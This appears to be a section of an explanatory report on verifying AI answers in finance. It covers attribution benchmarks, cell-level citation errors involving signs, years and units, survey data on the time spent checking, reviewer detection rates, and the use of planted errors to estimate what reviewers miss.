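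Training helps models find the source of an answer, at least when the source is a larger area of a page. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, tested 16 models on finding the paragraph, table or picture that supported an answer. Even models with more than 30 billion parameters rarely scored above 35%. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained more than 20 points after training on the task and then outperformed the larger ones. But the test marks a table with one box around the whole table, so a correct box doesn't show the reader which year a figure came from.

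Many programs that extract text from PDFs also record where each word is on the page. If a product keeps those positions, it can use them to draw the box around (40), so the model doesn't have to estimate where the box goes.

### When a correct link supports a false sentence

A link can lead to a real cell that contains the right digits and still not support the claim:

| Sentence in the answer | Linked cell | Does the cell support it? |
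|---|---|---|
| "The operating loss in FY2025 was $40,000." | B9: (40) | Yes |
| "Operating profit in FY2025 was $40,000." | B9: (40) | No, the brackets mark a loss |
| "Operating profit in FY2025 was $20,000." | C9: 20 | No, column C is FY2024 |
| "The operating loss in FY2025 was $40 million." | B9: (40) | No, the table is in thousands |

A program that only checks whether the cell contains the number would accept all four, just as Nandula's quotation check accepted answers with the wrong unit or year.

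A product could make these errors much easier to see by displaying the cell with its row label, column heading and unit note. The second sentence would then appear next to "Operating profit or loss, FY2025, (40), in thousands of dollars". The reader still has to look at the cell, but someone who understands the brackets can then spot the reversal in a few seconds.

### How much people check, and how much they find

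Datarails' *Finance Teams Now Spend a Quarter of Their Week Fact-Checking AI* (2026) reports that finance teams spend 26% of their working week verifying or correcting AI output, or about ten hours in a 40-hour week. Datarails sells software to finance teams, so it benefits if the problem seems large.

The figure comes from an online survey of 270 finance leaders at large US companies, described in *CFOs spend 26% of time checking AI outputs, survey finds* (Bacudo, 2026). It is the leaders' estimate, not a measurement of hours worked. All of them already used AI, so the survey can't show how common AI is in finance. Only 5% trusted AI to produce reports for the board without human review, and 65% chose confident answers based on the wrong data as their most common frustration. That category could include silent inversions as well as answers based on an outdated file.

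The time people spend checking doesn't measure how many errors they find. In He and colleagues' test, people found only 44% of the planted reasoning errors. Suppose a report contains two such errors and a reviewer has an independent 44% chance of finding each. The reviewer would find both 19% of the time and miss both 31% of the time.

Checking AI output may be harder in one respect, because most of it is right. Luo and colleagues' investment memos contained about 54 checkable claims each, and fewer than 2% of them were wrong. If a reviewer needs three minutes to find the source of each claim, checking a memo takes 2 hours and 42 minutes. With reliable links and 30 seconds per claim, it takes 27 minutes. Either way, the reviewer confirms about fifty claims for every one that is wrong, so it is easy to start approving them without checking them.

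People can still catch errors that automatic checks miss. In the *NumTrace* review, the financial analyst examined 14 figures for groups of managers. The scoring program had accepted the meaning of all 14 figures, but the analyst judged 11 of them wrong. The analyst had the original filings and knew what the figures were supposed to represent.

In that review, the analyst saw verdicts from two language models before deciding, and Zhu and colleagues warn that these may have influenced some of the judgements. Overreliance on a model's answer is a particular risk with silent inversions. A reviewer who has just read "profit of $40,000" and then sees (40) may check that the digits match without noticing that the parentheses mark a loss.

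Reversing the order should reduce that risk. The product could show the reviewer the cell first and ask for its sign, year and unit before revealing the model's sentence. This would be tedious for 54 claims but manageable for the few that affect a decision, such as a claim about whether the company made a profit.

A finance team can also plant known errors to measure what share its reviewers catch. Suppose it plants 20, such as flipped signs and swapped years, among several hundred answers, and the reviewers find 14, or 70%. If they also find seven real errors, a rough estimate of the total number of real errors is 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10, so about three remain. The estimate is too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones. The team has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the answers.
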